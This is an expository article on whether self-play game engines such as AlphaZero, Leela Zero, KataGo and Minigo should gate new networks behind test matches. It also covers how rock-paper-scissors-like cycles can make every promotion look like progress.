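The number of games a test needs also depends on the size of the gains it is designed to detect. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists hypotheses of 0 and 2 Elo for Stockfish's first test, but 0 and 10 for engines outside the top 200, where improvements tend to be larger. By the inverse-square rule, the wider test needs about a twenty-fifth as many games. A test designed for tiny gains can use more games than necessary when the difference is large. In *sprt and margin of error*, after another developer's test took 273 games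 to accept a version with 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, Linscott recommends different settings for gains of 60 or 70 points.

In self-play training, developers don't know in advance what share of candidates will be better, and Van den Bergh expected that share to change quickly. Statisticians usually respond to such uncertainty with a strict threshold, which he said worked extremely well for Stockfish. But unlike a bad Stockfish patch, a network that has become weaker can recover with more training. He thought accepting a regression might therefore do little harm, and might even help the network escape a point where every small change makes it worse.

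## Why did AlphaZero drop the gate, and what do controlled comparisons show?

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without a gate. DeepMind's researchers gave no explicit reason for removing it and published no comparison with a gated version. In the most direct comparison, from another project called ELF OpenGo, a small network trained without a gate beat one trained with a gate by 100 games to 0. But the two training systems also differed in other ways, which probably explain much of that result.

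### What AlphaZero changed

The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues describes a single network that is updated continually. Self-play always uses the latest parameters, with no test match to select a best player. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the version published in *Science* in 2018, keeps this design.

Dropping the gate removed all three of its functions. The newest network generated the training games even if it was weaker than an earlier one. No candidate had to beat an incumbent, and the final player was the fully trained network, whether or not an earlier one was stronger. The researchers played matches between networks from different stages of training only to draw rating curves.

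AlphaZero dropped the gate without replacing it. The current network chose the moves for both sides, with no opponent pool or league, and older networks influenced training only through their games in the replay buffer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that new games should be slightly better than those already in the buffer, because the program searches before each move. Always using the latest network assumes that each new network is better, without the test that a gate provides.

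Both AlphaZero papers list the removal of the gate among the differences from AlphaGo Zero, without explaining it. The only hint of a reason is that AlphaZero updates its network continually "rather than waiting for an iteration to complete", which suggests that the researchers wanted to avoid delays. The *Science* paper adds that independent training runs reached similar strength. Training without a gate was therefore repeatable at DeepMind's scale, but that doesn't show that training with one would have done worse.

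Other developers have adopted the design. OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, includes a version of AlphaZero that sends every update straight to all the processes that generate games. It also runs separate matches against a standard tree search, but only to track progress.

### Bad data and stale data

A gate protects the training data from bad checkpoints, which matters more the longer the checkpoints stay bad. At AlphaGo Zero's average rate, a checkpoint that generated games until the next one arrived would have supplied only 1.4% of the replay buffer, so one bad checkpoint would do little damage. A long decline would be more serious, because games by weak networks would gradually fill the buffer.

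A gate offers less protection when the problem is how the program generates its data. An earlier version of Braun's chess program searched late positions only briefly and left them out of training. The network then often failed to convert winning positions before games reached the maximum length, and the program labelled these unfinished games with unreliable estimates from the brief searches. Training on those labels made the network even worse at finishing games. At worst, around 30% of games reached the limit. An incumbent playing under the same rules would have produced the same kind of data.

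The main argument against a gate is that it makes the training data stale. The newest network is trained on games played by the incumbent, which may be many checkpoints old. If the newest network is better, its searches would provide better examples.

Stale data can also delay the correction of mistakes. Suppose a chess candidate begins to overrate a risky attack. Without a gate, it will play the attack in training games, the attacking side will often lose, and the network can learn from those losses. If a gate rejects the candidate, the incumbent keeps generating the games, and the attack rarely appears in them. A network might also play worse for a while as it learns a new style, and a gate would hold back the games that could help it improve.

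For AlphaGo Zero, the gate probably added little delay while the program was improving quickly. If each checkpoint added 10 Elo points, the average incumbent would last between three and four checkpoints, or about 20 minutes. The games in a full replay buffer were already nearly four hours old on average. A gate causes the longest delays when progress is slow. If each checkpoint added only 1 point, about half of all incumbents would last at least 13 checkpoints, or well over an hour.

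Training on older games can still help. Wang and colleagues trained their Othello program on games from the latest 1, 20 or 40 rounds of self-play. Using only the latest round produced the lowest training error, but they attributed this to overfitting, in which a network fits a narrow set of examples too closely. With 40 rounds, the program's rating quickly reached a stable level. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026), a study of a board game with unequal sides, found that a larger replay buffer made training substantially more stable.

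A larger buffer mixes games from more networks, but a gate reduces that number. AlphaGo Zero's buffer covered the training time of about 70 checkpoints. If one in every three or four checkpoints was promoted, the buffer would have contained games from only about 20 networks.

Frequent updates add overhead even without a gate. Braun tried sending a new network to self-play every 100 training steps, but the system spent too much time saving, converting and checking networks, so he settled on every 500.

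Some of those checks can catch some bad networks without a match. The software that prepared Braun's networks for fast play once changed their predictions without reporting an error, so the program now compares the converted network's predictions with the original's before using it. Training loss, which measures how far a network's predictions are from its training targets, was less reliable. Braun first used it to decide when a larger network could replace a smaller one, and accepted a larger network that was about 270 Elo points weaker, with an expected score of only 17%. The larger network must now score at least 48% in two consecutive matches.

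### AlphaZero's match against AlphaGo Zero

In the preprint's 100-game match, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, winning 31 of its 50 games as White and 29 as Black. An equally strong program would win at least 60 games about 3% of the time. The score corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, but with so few games the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 140.

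AlphaZero was probably stronger, but the gate was only one of many differences between the two training runs:

| | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaZero, 2017 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Training on rotated and reflected positions | yes | no |
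| Gate | 55% | none |

AlphaZero played more than four times as many games as AlphaGo Zero, with half as much search per move. If the games were equally long, it did about twice as much search in total. It also trained on twice as many positions per step, although it couldn't use the symmetry of the Go board to create extra examples. The match shows that a program can reach at least AlphaGo Zero's level without a gate, but not that the gate held AlphaGo Zero back.

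In the *Science* paper, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues took this as evidence that a general method could match one that used symmetry to generate eight times as much data.

Training times don't settle whether dropping the gate helped, because they differed between two AlphaZero runs that both lacked one. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours and 165,000 steps. In the *Science* paper, it took 30 hours but only 74,000 steps. Other changes must account for the difference. The preprint's run trained the network on 64 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the later run used 16.

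### The ELF OpenGo comparison

ELF OpenGo is an open-source Go program that Facebook researchers modelled on AlphaZero. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained one small network with a gate and one without, each from scratch for 12 hours. Both networks had 5 blocks of layers with 64 filters (pattern detectors) per layer, while the project's main run used 20 blocks and 256 filters. The network trained without a gate won all 100 games against the other. If the games were independent, its true win rate was very likely at least 97%, a lead of about 600 Elo points.

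Tian and colleagues credit asynchrony, meaning that the parts of the system run without waiting for one another and so generate more games. But AlphaGo Zero's self-play, training and testing also ran asynchronously. A gate doesn't require the rest of the system to stop. ELF OpenGo's "AlphaGo Zero mode" was much more rigid than the original:

- The self-play machines generated a set number of games before the optimiser ran 1,000 steps.
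- Other machines then tested the new network against the incumbent.
- If the new network passed, all the machines abandoned their unfinished games and restarted with it.
- If it failed, the self-play machines had to generate more games before the optimiser could run another 1,000 steps.

Abandoning games wasted a lot of computation because each one took about an hour. Each graphics processor ran many games at once, which used the hardware well but slowed down each game. In "AlphaZero mode", a game continued when a new network arrived, so one network might play the opening and another the endgame. Tian and colleagues found that this mixing had only a mild effect.

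Switching to AlphaZero mode increased the rate of self-play more than fivefold. The number of games per training step rose by only about 50%, so the rate of training must have more than tripled. If the small networks sped up by similar amounts, the one without a gate had about five times as many games and three times as many training steps in its 12 hours. That difference could easily produce a one-sided match even if the gate did no harm.

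There are too few test games to explain such a large difference. The main run generated about 13 games per training step, so the slower mode probably generated around 9. At that rate, a 400-game match after every 1,000 steps would add less than 5% to the number of games.

A gate could still have caused delays in an asynchronous version of ELF OpenGo. A full match takes at least as long as its slowest game. The optimiser finished a network every 10 to 15 minutes, so if test games also took an hour, it would have produced another four to six networks before the match ended. AlphaGo Zero could avoid this delay because its games were much faster, as long as it played enough of them at once.

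Asynchrony is therefore a good explanation for ELF OpenGo's result, but a poor one for any advantage AlphaZero had over AlphaGo Zero. The researchers did not report the run needed to isolate the gate, which would have added one to the asynchronous system while keeping the numbers of games and training steps the same. They also trained only one network with each method.

### Evidence from smaller programs

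*Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* avoids one of these problems, because its programs alternated between self-play and training whether or not they had a gate. The researchers trained each version of the program three times to play Racing Kings, a race between kings on a chessboard, and tested them all against the same version of Stockfish. However, they designed the experiment to test a curriculum that begins with the end of the game, and they drew no conclusion about the gate.

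The program that used the curriculum without a gate lost some skill partway through training, and the paper mentions no similar loss in the gated runs. This is weak evidence for gating, because the researchers linked the loss to changes in the curriculum.

*Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers with Heuristics, Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with gating on a small board with six pieces per player. A new network normally had to win more than 55% of its games against the best one, and the researchers also considered its results against a human player. When they tried other thresholds, or always updated a single network, they saw "little difference" in win rates against humans. They gave no figures and called these experiments preliminary.

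Two features of the study could have hidden an effect. The researchers varied a training method in which the network first learned to imitate a simple strategy of moving pieces as far forward as possible, so it didn't start from random play. The gate also affected only one side of each training game. The newest network always played the other side, so its mistakes could still appear in the data.

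Wang and colleagues compared three thresholds for their Othello program, each with a 40-game match. The last two columns show the chance of passing if there are no draws.

| Threshold | Wins needed | Equally strong candidate | Candidate with a 60% true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 56% | 93% |
| 60% | 24 | 13% | 57% |
| 70% | 28 | 1% | 13% |

The 60% threshold produced the highest Elo rating. The program improved too slowly with the 70% threshold, which fits the argument that a very strict gate slows learning, since this gate would reject most candidates that were about 70 Elo points stronger than the incumbent. But the researchers trained only one program per threshold and none without a gate, so they couldn't tell whether 60% was better than having no gate.

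Braun's 2026 chess program shows that always-latest training can also work on a much smaller budget than DeepMind's. The final training run cost about $43 in rented computing, and the program reached a rating of 3,251 on a scale based on matches against Stockfish. Braun didn't train a version with a gate on routine updates, so the result doesn't show whether always-latest training is better than gating.

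Both Braun and the ELF OpenGo researchers still used matches to choose their final player. ELF OpenGo's strength fluctuated considerably throughout the main run, even when the network was changing more slowly. Tian and colleagues played networks from different stages against each other and chose one from step 1.29 million, although training had continued to 1.5 million. Braun tested the program against Stockfish and chose a checkpoint from near its peak in those matches.

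## What did open-source projects find with strict, loose and absent gates?

Open-source projects have built strong programs with strict gates, loose gates and no gate. None of the projects below trained the same program with and without a gate under otherwise equal conditions, so we can't tell from their results which rule works best. Their records do show how each rule worked over months of training, and which problems a gate caught or missed.

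| Project | How a new network took over | Lowest passing score |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero (Go) | match of about 400 games | 55% |
| KataGo (Go), 2019 run | match of 200 games | 50% |
| Leela Chess Zero, from 29 March 2018 | match | 43% (50 Elo weaker) |
| Leela Chess Zero, from 7 April 2018 | match | 30% (150 Elo weaker) |
| SAI (Go), second 9×9 run | best of ten candidates | none |
| SAI, first 9×9 run, and Minigo (Go) | automatically | none |

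### Leela Zero kept the 55% rule

Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, first released in October 2017. Volunteers generated the self-play games, and the lead developer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, trained the networks. A candidate had to win 55% of the games in a 400-game match, as in AlphaGo Zero. The project also used a sequential test, which is why many matches ended after only a few dozen games, according to its FAQ.

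Leela Zero already had its gate when DeepMind published AlphaZero, and kept it. The gate also suited its way of training. In the discussion of Linscott's announcement about Leela Chess Zero, one contributor explained that Leela Zero saved candidates at several points in each round of training, and that the gate would reject any that were overfitted.

The drawback was long waits between promotions. Forum users were already discussing the problem in *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) that January. In April, hydrogenpi7 (2018) complained in *My concerns about Leela Zero current status and the way its* that the project often went almost a week without a promotion and had rejected a network that scored 54.94%. Chance affects a 400-game match enough that 54.94% is practically the same evidence as 55%, but any fixed threshold will produce near misses like this.

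The user wanted to accept any network that won more than 50% of its games, or to lower the threshold to 53% or 52% after several days without a promotion. Several small improvements might then add up to more than one large one. According to the user, Pascutto wanted either to keep the 55% rule or to drop gating entirely. The user opposed dropping it because a network that won only 15% of its games could then replace the current best.

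The replies were unsympathetic. One pointed out that the user had been complaining about a stall for months while the program kept improving. The gate may not have been the main cause of the slow progress. Leela Zero was still using a fairly small network, which its developers were preparing to replace with a larger one, and a network close to its limit improves slowly under any gating rule.

Even a strict gate did not guarantee large gains. In *LZ's progression*, the forum user And cited extensive tests that put the true gain at about 5 Elo points per promoted network since network 174. A candidate 5 points stronger than the incumbent has only about a 5% chance of winning 220 of 400 games, so the project would have needed about 20 such candidates for each promotion.

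The developers of SAI, a program based on Leela Zero, later used the 55% rule in an experiment on a 9×9 board. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained this program to maximize its points instead of its chance of winning. They tested one candidate after every 2,000 self-play games, and their figures show how promotions became rarer:

| Self-play games so far | Candidates tested | Promotions |
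|---|---|---|
| 0 to 150,000 | 75 | 25 |
| 150,000 to 720,000 | 285 | 18 |
| 720,000 to 908,000 | 94 | 7 |
| 908,000 to 1.4 million | 246 | fewer than 10 |

The researchers used the gate to detect stalls as well as to choose networks. When candidates kept failing, they switched to a larger network. They had decided in advance to end the run after 40 cycles without a promotion, and they reached that limit at 1.4 million games. The final player was weaker than SAI, but the two programs had different training goals, so the gate was not necessarily the cause.

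### Leela Chess Zero moved close to accepting everything

On 29 March 2018, Leela Chess Zero replaced its 55% rule with one that accepted any network measured at no more than 50 Elo points below the incumbent, which is equivalent to a score of at least 43%. Linscott described the new rule as "basically 'always-promote'" with a safeguard against large regressions.

Contributors gave several reasons for the change:

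- **Noise:** A network that measured 18 points weaker might not be weaker at all.
- **Faster feedback:** A new network that generates games immediately can learn from the consequences of what it has just been taught.
- **Local optima:** A network may have to get worse before it can get better, which is the problem Samuel called a secondary maximum.
- **Faults:** A network damaged by a bug would still fail.

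Unlike Leela Zero, Leela Chess Zero produced only one network per round of training, gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. This usually brought faster improvement but sometimes produced an overfitted network. The contributor who explained this thought a limit of −50 was a good compromise for catching the bad networks.

In theory, the limit suited that purpose well. In a match of 500 independent games without draws, it would pass about 97% of candidates 20 points weaker than the incumbent, but fewer than one in a thousand of those 100 points weaker.

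The main objection to the loose gate was that small losses could accumulate. One user noted that three recently accepted networks had measured 46, 28 and 18 points weaker than their predecessors, a total of 92, while the gate would have rejected a single drop of 56. Another, Lyudmil Antonov, counted three major dips in the project's progress graph, which had taken about 30 networks in total to recover from. He blamed the loose gate for removing the pressure to improve, although he admitted that the slowdown had started before the rule changed.

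Antonov compared the rule to natural selection, without which harmful mutations build up. Dorus Peelen replied that these networks changed through training rather than random mutation. A single training step might make a network worse, but the search keeps supplying better moves to learn from, so training generally improves the network over time. Leela Chess Zero could therefore improve without a gate, whereas Pollack and Blair's backgammon program made random changes and could improve only by accepting the good ones.

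It was harder to tell whether the program had really regressed. Peelen pointed out that network 92 had beaten network 83 in the direct match described earlier. Another user then played network 94 against network 83 with a prepared set of openings, and after 64 games the newer network was about 40 points behind. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size in so few games. The user also noticed that the newer network had begun to prefer three minor pieces to a queen. This often led to a loss, but earlier versions had not tried it.

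Some participants expected the project to need a stricter gate once progress slowed. Peelen thought that would be the worst time to introduce one, because a network near its limit makes only small gains and a strict gate would reject most of them. He suggested using a strict test only to choose the best network for playing, and letting almost every new network generate training games. AlphaGo Zero had used one gate for both purposes.

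On 7 April, a user asked why the project was using network 102, which had measured more than 100 points weaker than network 101. Linscott answered that he had changed the limit to −150 and that the matches were not representative, because of the narrow openings described earlier.

### KataGo made its gate light, then optional

KataGo's 2019 run used the 200-game gate described earlier. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that the run used at most 28 GPUs, two of which played the gating matches. For most of the run, 24 others generated self-play games. The run produced about 950 candidates, one for roughly every million positions of training. At 200 games each, the gating matches added about 5% to the run's 4.2 million self-play games.

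Each candidate was a weighted average of several recent networks. The program saved the network's parameters after about every 250,000 training positions and made a new candidate after every four saves, giving each save three-quarters of the weight of the next newer one. Averaging smooths out some of the random variation between saves, so it probably reduced the number of bad candidates before any match took place.

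The developers also made the matches less random than the training games. They turned off handicap games and the extra noise in the search, and always gave White the same number of bonus points for moving second.

KataGo's *Selfplay Training*, a guide to training your own networks, makes the gate optional. Training without it is faster, saves computing power and "works perfectly fine", according to the guide. It recommends a gate mainly at the start, to help with debugging and to check that the network is getting stronger.

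KataGo's current public run, which began in November 2020 and was still active in late 2026, rates networks in separate games. KataGo's training site lists 958 networks, 106 million training games and 2.1 million rating games, about 2% as many as the training games. The site doesn't mention any score that a network must reach before it can generate games. It lists the latest network separately from the strongest one with a reliable rating, though in late 2026 these were the same.

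KataGo's maintainers announce major network changes themselves. In April 2026 they began self-play with a network trained by outside contributors, and in August they announced a switch to transformers, a newer type of network. The rating games match each network against a variety of others. According to the site, this helps avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the ratings may still be slightly too high because KataGo's networks play only one another.

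### Minigo and SAI did without a pass mark

Minigo, an open-source Go project, followed AlphaZero and did not test new networks before using them. *Results*, the project's log, describes a run that produced 865 networks and 22 million games in about two weeks. Strength varied greatly between successive networks, and the variation seemed to grow as training continued. The developers didn't know whether this came from the number of positions in each training step, the number of games per network, or something else. ELF OpenGo, which also trained its main network without a gate, showed similar swings in strength.

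The developers played matches between networks only to rate them. When their fifth run stalled, they restarted training from network 173 of that run, partly because it had performed relatively well. They did by hand, and much later, what a gate does after every match. Training without a gate let the program explore freely, but they had to discard all the training after network 173.

*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of promoting networks on the 9×9 board. In the first run, a new network took over automatically after each round of about 2,000 self-play games. In the second, the team saved ten candidates during each round, played each against the previous network and promoted the one with the best result. They couldn't tell whether this improved learning, but it seemed to reduce the swings in strength.

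SAI (2019) describes a later version of this method in its wiki. Each of the ten candidates plays a 50-game match, and the best one replaces the current network even if it wins fewer than half its games. The aim is only to avoid very bad networks, and such short matches can't do much more. If all ten candidates were as strong as the current network, the best of them would still win about 61% of its games on average, by luck. But a candidate 200 points weaker than the others would almost never come first.

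SAI's ten short matches per round total 500 games, compared with 5,120 self-play games. This overhead of about 10% is larger than AlphaGo Zero's. SAI also estimates the new network's rating from separate matches against recent networks and a fixed panel of 16 others.

### Final strength can't settle the question

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that Leela Zero's last few networks were rated well above ELF OpenGo's final one, but this doesn't show that strict gating helped, because the two programs differed in other ways. Leela Zero's final network had twice as many blocks of layers, and both programs were rated using the same number of search positions, which favors the larger network. Leela Zero also trained for years instead of about two weeks, and some of its training games came from ELF OpenGo's networks. Bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run, which biases the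 comparison against it.

KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the computation. It had a light gate, but it also had many other improvements. Its developer measured the effects of six improvements, not including the gate, by removing each in a separate short run, and estimated that together they made training about nine times faster.

Minigo's networks, trained without a gate, reached professional strength but for a long time could not beat Leela Zero. This puzzled the developers, who were following AlphaZero's supposedly equal or better method. During their fourteenth run, they changed the value that the search assigns to moves it has not yet tried, so that it treated them as losses until it had examined them. The program, still without a gate, became much stronger and, as *Results* reports, soon beat the last Leela Zero network trained without ELF OpenGo's games. Comparing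 the two projects before this change could therefore have misled someone into blaming the missing gate.

### The gate as a check for faults

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, KataGo and SAI disagreed about how strict a gate should be, but all valued gates as protection against broken or very weak networks. Detecting such networks takes far less precision than proving a small improvement, because a serious fault can lower a network's rating by 100 Elo points or more.

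The clearest example comes from Leela Chess Zero's Test40 training run. *Test40 update* (killrducky, 2019) describes a bug in how the program handled negative values of gamma, a multiplier that rescales signals inside the network. Nobody had noticed the bug because most networks had no negative gammas. After the developers lowered the learning rate for the second time, many new networks had them and played erratically, at least 100 points below their normal strength. The gate rejected these networks, which prevented further lasting damage to the run while the developers fixed the bug.

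The same run had a second fault that developed despite the gate. When a pawn could promote either by capturing a piece or by moving straight ahead, the network put nearly all its probability on the capture. It therefore often overlooked the opponent's option to push the pawn, and blundered. A gate can easily miss this kind of fault. If the incumbent has the same fault, it won't exploit the candidate's mistakes, and if the fault develops gradually, a candidate may never lose enough games in a single match to be rejected.

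Something similar may have happened a year earlier. In May 2018, when the project's progress had stalled, Albert Silver reported in *Lczero stalled in progress?* (2018) that a serious bug had affected training and made the program refuse to capture an undefended queen. By then the gate accepted networks up to 150 points weaker, but a stricter gate might not have helped if both sides in each match had the same problem.

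A gate would also let through bugs that slow learning without stopping it. In Minigo's first run, the developers set up one type of layer incorrectly, which they thought had probably slowed progress about tenfold. The program still improved rapidly, so its new networks would probably have kept beating the old ones.

The developers found a later bug by other means. After they rewrote the code that prepared the training data, the network's prediction errors fell much further than expected. The network also gave very different evaluations of the same board when they rotated or reflected it, although neither changes the value of a position in Go. They stopped the run when they discovered that the new code was training the network on what was effectively noise.

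## Can every new version beat the last while none gets better?

Every new version can beat the last without any overall improvement in any game where strategies beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. Longer matches would have reduced the false progress described earlier, which came from luck, but they don't help here because each new version really does beat the one before it.

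### What a gate guarantees in a transitive game

Here, one player beats another if its expected score against that player is above 50%. A set of players is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A cycle is a chain of players in which each one beats the one before and the first beats the last. Statisticians use a very similar condition called weak stochastic transitivity. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), it holds exactly when the win probabilities are compatible with some overall ranking.

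A noiseless gate would always measure the true expected score and promote a candidate only if it beats the incumbent. If the first three incumbents are A, B and C, then B beats A and C beats B, so by transitivity C also beats A. The same reasoning applies to every later promotion, so each new incumbent beats all the earlier ones. No earlier incumbent can return, because it would have to beat itself, and a player's expected score against itself is exactly 50%. With N strategies, the gate can therefore make at most N − 1 promotions.

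This rules out going in circles, but the run may still not reach the best strategy. Training might never produce it, or a strict gate might reject it.

The argument assumes that if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A. This can be false if the game has cycles.

### Three promotions in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose three players choose their moves at random. The rock player chooses rock 60% of the time and each of the other moves 20% of the time. The paper player and the scissors player favour their own moves in the same way.

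The paper player beats the rock player in 44% of games (0.6 × 0.6 from paper against rock, plus 0.2 × 0.2 from each of the other two winning combinations). It draws 28% and loses 28%. Counting each draw as half a win, it scores 58%, a lead of 56 Elo points. It would pass a 400-game match with AlphaGo Zero's threshold about 92% of the time.

By symmetry, the scissors player scores 58% against the paper player, and the rock player scores 58% against the scissors player. Three promotions bring the run back to where it started:

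| Incumbent | Score against the previous incumbent | Self-play Elo | Highest score an opponent can get against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock player | – | 0 | 70% |
| Paper player | 58% | 56 | 70% |
| Scissors player | 58% | 112 | 70% |
| Rock player again | 58% | 168 | 70% |

The last column shows the score of a best response, the strategy that does best against a given opponent. The best response to the rock player is to play paper every time, which wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%, for a score of 70%. Perfect play would hold every opponent to 50%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the rock player's exploitability, which is how much more it concedes to a best response than perfect play would. After three promotions and 168 points of apparent gain, the exploitability has not changed.

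Perfect play in this game means choosing each move a third of the time, at random. No opponent can average more than 50% against this even mix, but the mix also averages only 50% against every incumbent. In a 400-game match, it would pass the gate only about 0.7% of the time. If it became the incumbent by luck, every later candidate would have the same 0.7% chance of replacing it, however exploitable that candidate was.

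The gate rewards candidates for exploiting the incumbent's weakness. Against the rock player, a candidate's score is 50% plus one-fifth of the difference between how often it plays paper and how often it plays scissors. The candidate with the best chance of passing therefore always plays paper. It scores 70%, but would always lose to an opponent who only plays scissors. To score 55%, a candidate must play paper at least 25 percentage points more often than scissors, and every such candidate has an exploitability of at least six points.

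A threshold above 50% gives some protection. If the three players chose their favourite moves only 50% of the time, each would score 53% against the one before and pass a 400-game match about 17% of the time, so the cycle would be much slower. But the incumbent would still be weak, since a best response would score 62.5% against it.

A single gating match can't reveal a cycle, because the shortest cycle has three members. An extra match against the version from two promotions earlier can reveal one. After two promotions worth 56 Elo points each, the scissors player should score 66% against the rock player, but it scores 42%.

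### Separating progress from cycles

Most games mix real differences in strength with cycles. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that the two can always be separated if both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss.

Write φ(v, w) for the payoff of player v against player w. This could be v's score minus 50%, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Balduzzi and colleagues use "transitive" in a stricter sense than the one above. In their transitive games, each player has a rating f, and every payoff is a difference between two ratings:

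φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a cyclic game, each player's payoffs average to zero over the whole population, so wins against some opponents balance losses against others. Every game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. A player's rating is its average payoff against the population. When two players meet, the transitive part of the payoff is the difference between their ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest.

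*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the split to the preferences used in training language models and proves that it is unique. If the remainder averages zero for every player, each player's rating must equal their average payoff over all opponents, plus a constant shared by all players. Any two sets of ratings that meet this condition can therefore differ only by a constant.

As an example, take three successive incumbents. B scores 60% against A, and C scores 60% against B, but A scores 55% against C. Counting each player's zero payoff against itself, the average payoffs are −1.7 percentage points for A, 0 for B and +1.7 for C. The payoffs then split as follows, in percentage points:

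| Match | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | +10 | +1.7 | +8.3 |
| C against B | +10 | +1.7 | +8.3 |
| A against C | +5 | −3.3 | +8.3 |

C is slightly better than A on average. But adding up the gains from the two promotions would put C 20 points ahead, six times the difference in their ratings.

The split depends on which players are in the population. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move. A gate always has the same limitation because it compares only two players at a time.

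### Why one rating is not enough

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple cyclic game, the disc game, to show what a rating leaves out. Each player is a point inside a circle with two coordinates, and the payoff is:

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This is twice the area of the triangle formed by v, w and the centre, with a plus sign if w lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from v. Every player away from the centre therefore beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise, while a player at the centre ties with everyone.

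Rock-paper-scissors can be represented in this game by placing rock, scissors and paper at equal distances from the centre, each a third of a turn counterclockwise from the one before. The even mix is at the centre. The three players from the example lie in the same directions as their favourite moves, but only 40% as far out. Payoffs between them are therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 times those between the pure moves, which matches the gap between 44% wins and 28% losses.

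*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that any game of this kind with finitely many strategies is a sum of disc games, and that the payoffs around a loop in a disc game add up to twice the area inside the loop. A run that keeps circling would add that amount on every lap. If ratings explained all the payoffs, the sum around any loop would be zero.

Elo ratings can't represent a cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one before, and the first would need a higher rating than the last. The best-fitting Elo ratings for the three rock-paper-scissors players are equal, so they predict a score of 50% in matches where the true score is 58%.

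*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains that ratings also depend on how many similar players are in the pool. Adding a second copy of scissors to a pool of rock, paper and scissors gives rock the best average score, although rock itself hasn't improved. Self-play training saves many near-copies, so a rating based on matches among all its checkpoints depends partly on how long the program kept each style.

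Elo can give the wrong order even when there are no cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of such cases. If A scores 55% against both B and C, and B scores 95% against C, then A beats both opponents but B has the higher average score, 70% against 55%. Elo ratings fitted to all three matches would therefore put B first. A noiseless gate needs only a consistent order, which this game has, while a self-play Elo also needs the differences between players to add up, which they don't here.

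Bertrand and colleagues suggest giving each player two numbers, its coordinates in a disc game. If the players' points surround the centre, the disc game contains a cycle through all of them. If the points all lie on one side of the centre, the game is transitive, and the two numbers can rank the players correctly in cases like the one above.

### Do cycles shrink as players get stronger?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that games people enjoy playing share a shape. Strategies are arranged by strength from bottom to top, and the width at each level shows how many of them form cycles there. The shape is wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another. It narrows toward the top, where skill matters more than style, and toward the bottom, where few strategies lose to everyone.

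The researchers first proved that real games contain enormous cycles, including one of at least 2^1000 strategies in full-size Go. The proof builds strategies that spend the first 360 moves signalling their identities to each other through the order in which they place stones. Each strategy then looks up whether it is supposed to beat this opponent, and either plays on or resigns. No sensible training method would produce such players.

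The main evidence comes from nine real games. Eight were small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth was the strategy video game StarCraft II, represented by 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 strategies, too many to list, so the researchers generated 2,000 players for each board game from standard search programs. They varied the depth of the search and used 50 random seeds for each setting, so that players of similar strength would behave differently. Nine hundred of the players tried to lose. Every pair played two games, with each player moving first once, and the researchers removed players whose results were identical.

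They then sorted the players into groups using Nash equilibria. In these games, a Nash equilibrium is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average, like the even mix in rock-paper-scissors. The strategies in the equilibrium formed the first group. The researchers removed them, found the equilibrium of the rest, and repeated this until none were left. A group of one means a single strategy is at least as good as everything below it, and a large group means many strategies counter one another. In all nine games, the largest groups were in the middle of the strength range.

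A simulated training run on the same data comes close to testing a gate. It started with a small population of the weakest strategies, then repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. With a population of one, this is a gate with no noise and a threshold just above 50%. In the real games, small populations cycled, while populations above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest strategy. In an artificial game that followed Elo ratings exactly, a population of one was enough. Always choosing the weakest candidate that passes makes this a harsh test, so an ordinary training run might do better.

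### How strong is the evidence?

The narrow top could partly result from how many strategies the researchers sampled at each level. They found the same shape in an artificial game where each payoff was the difference between two players' strengths plus random noise. The noise was equally large at every skill level, but most players had middling strength, so most cycles formed among them. The shape alone therefore doesn't show that cycles matter less among strong players.

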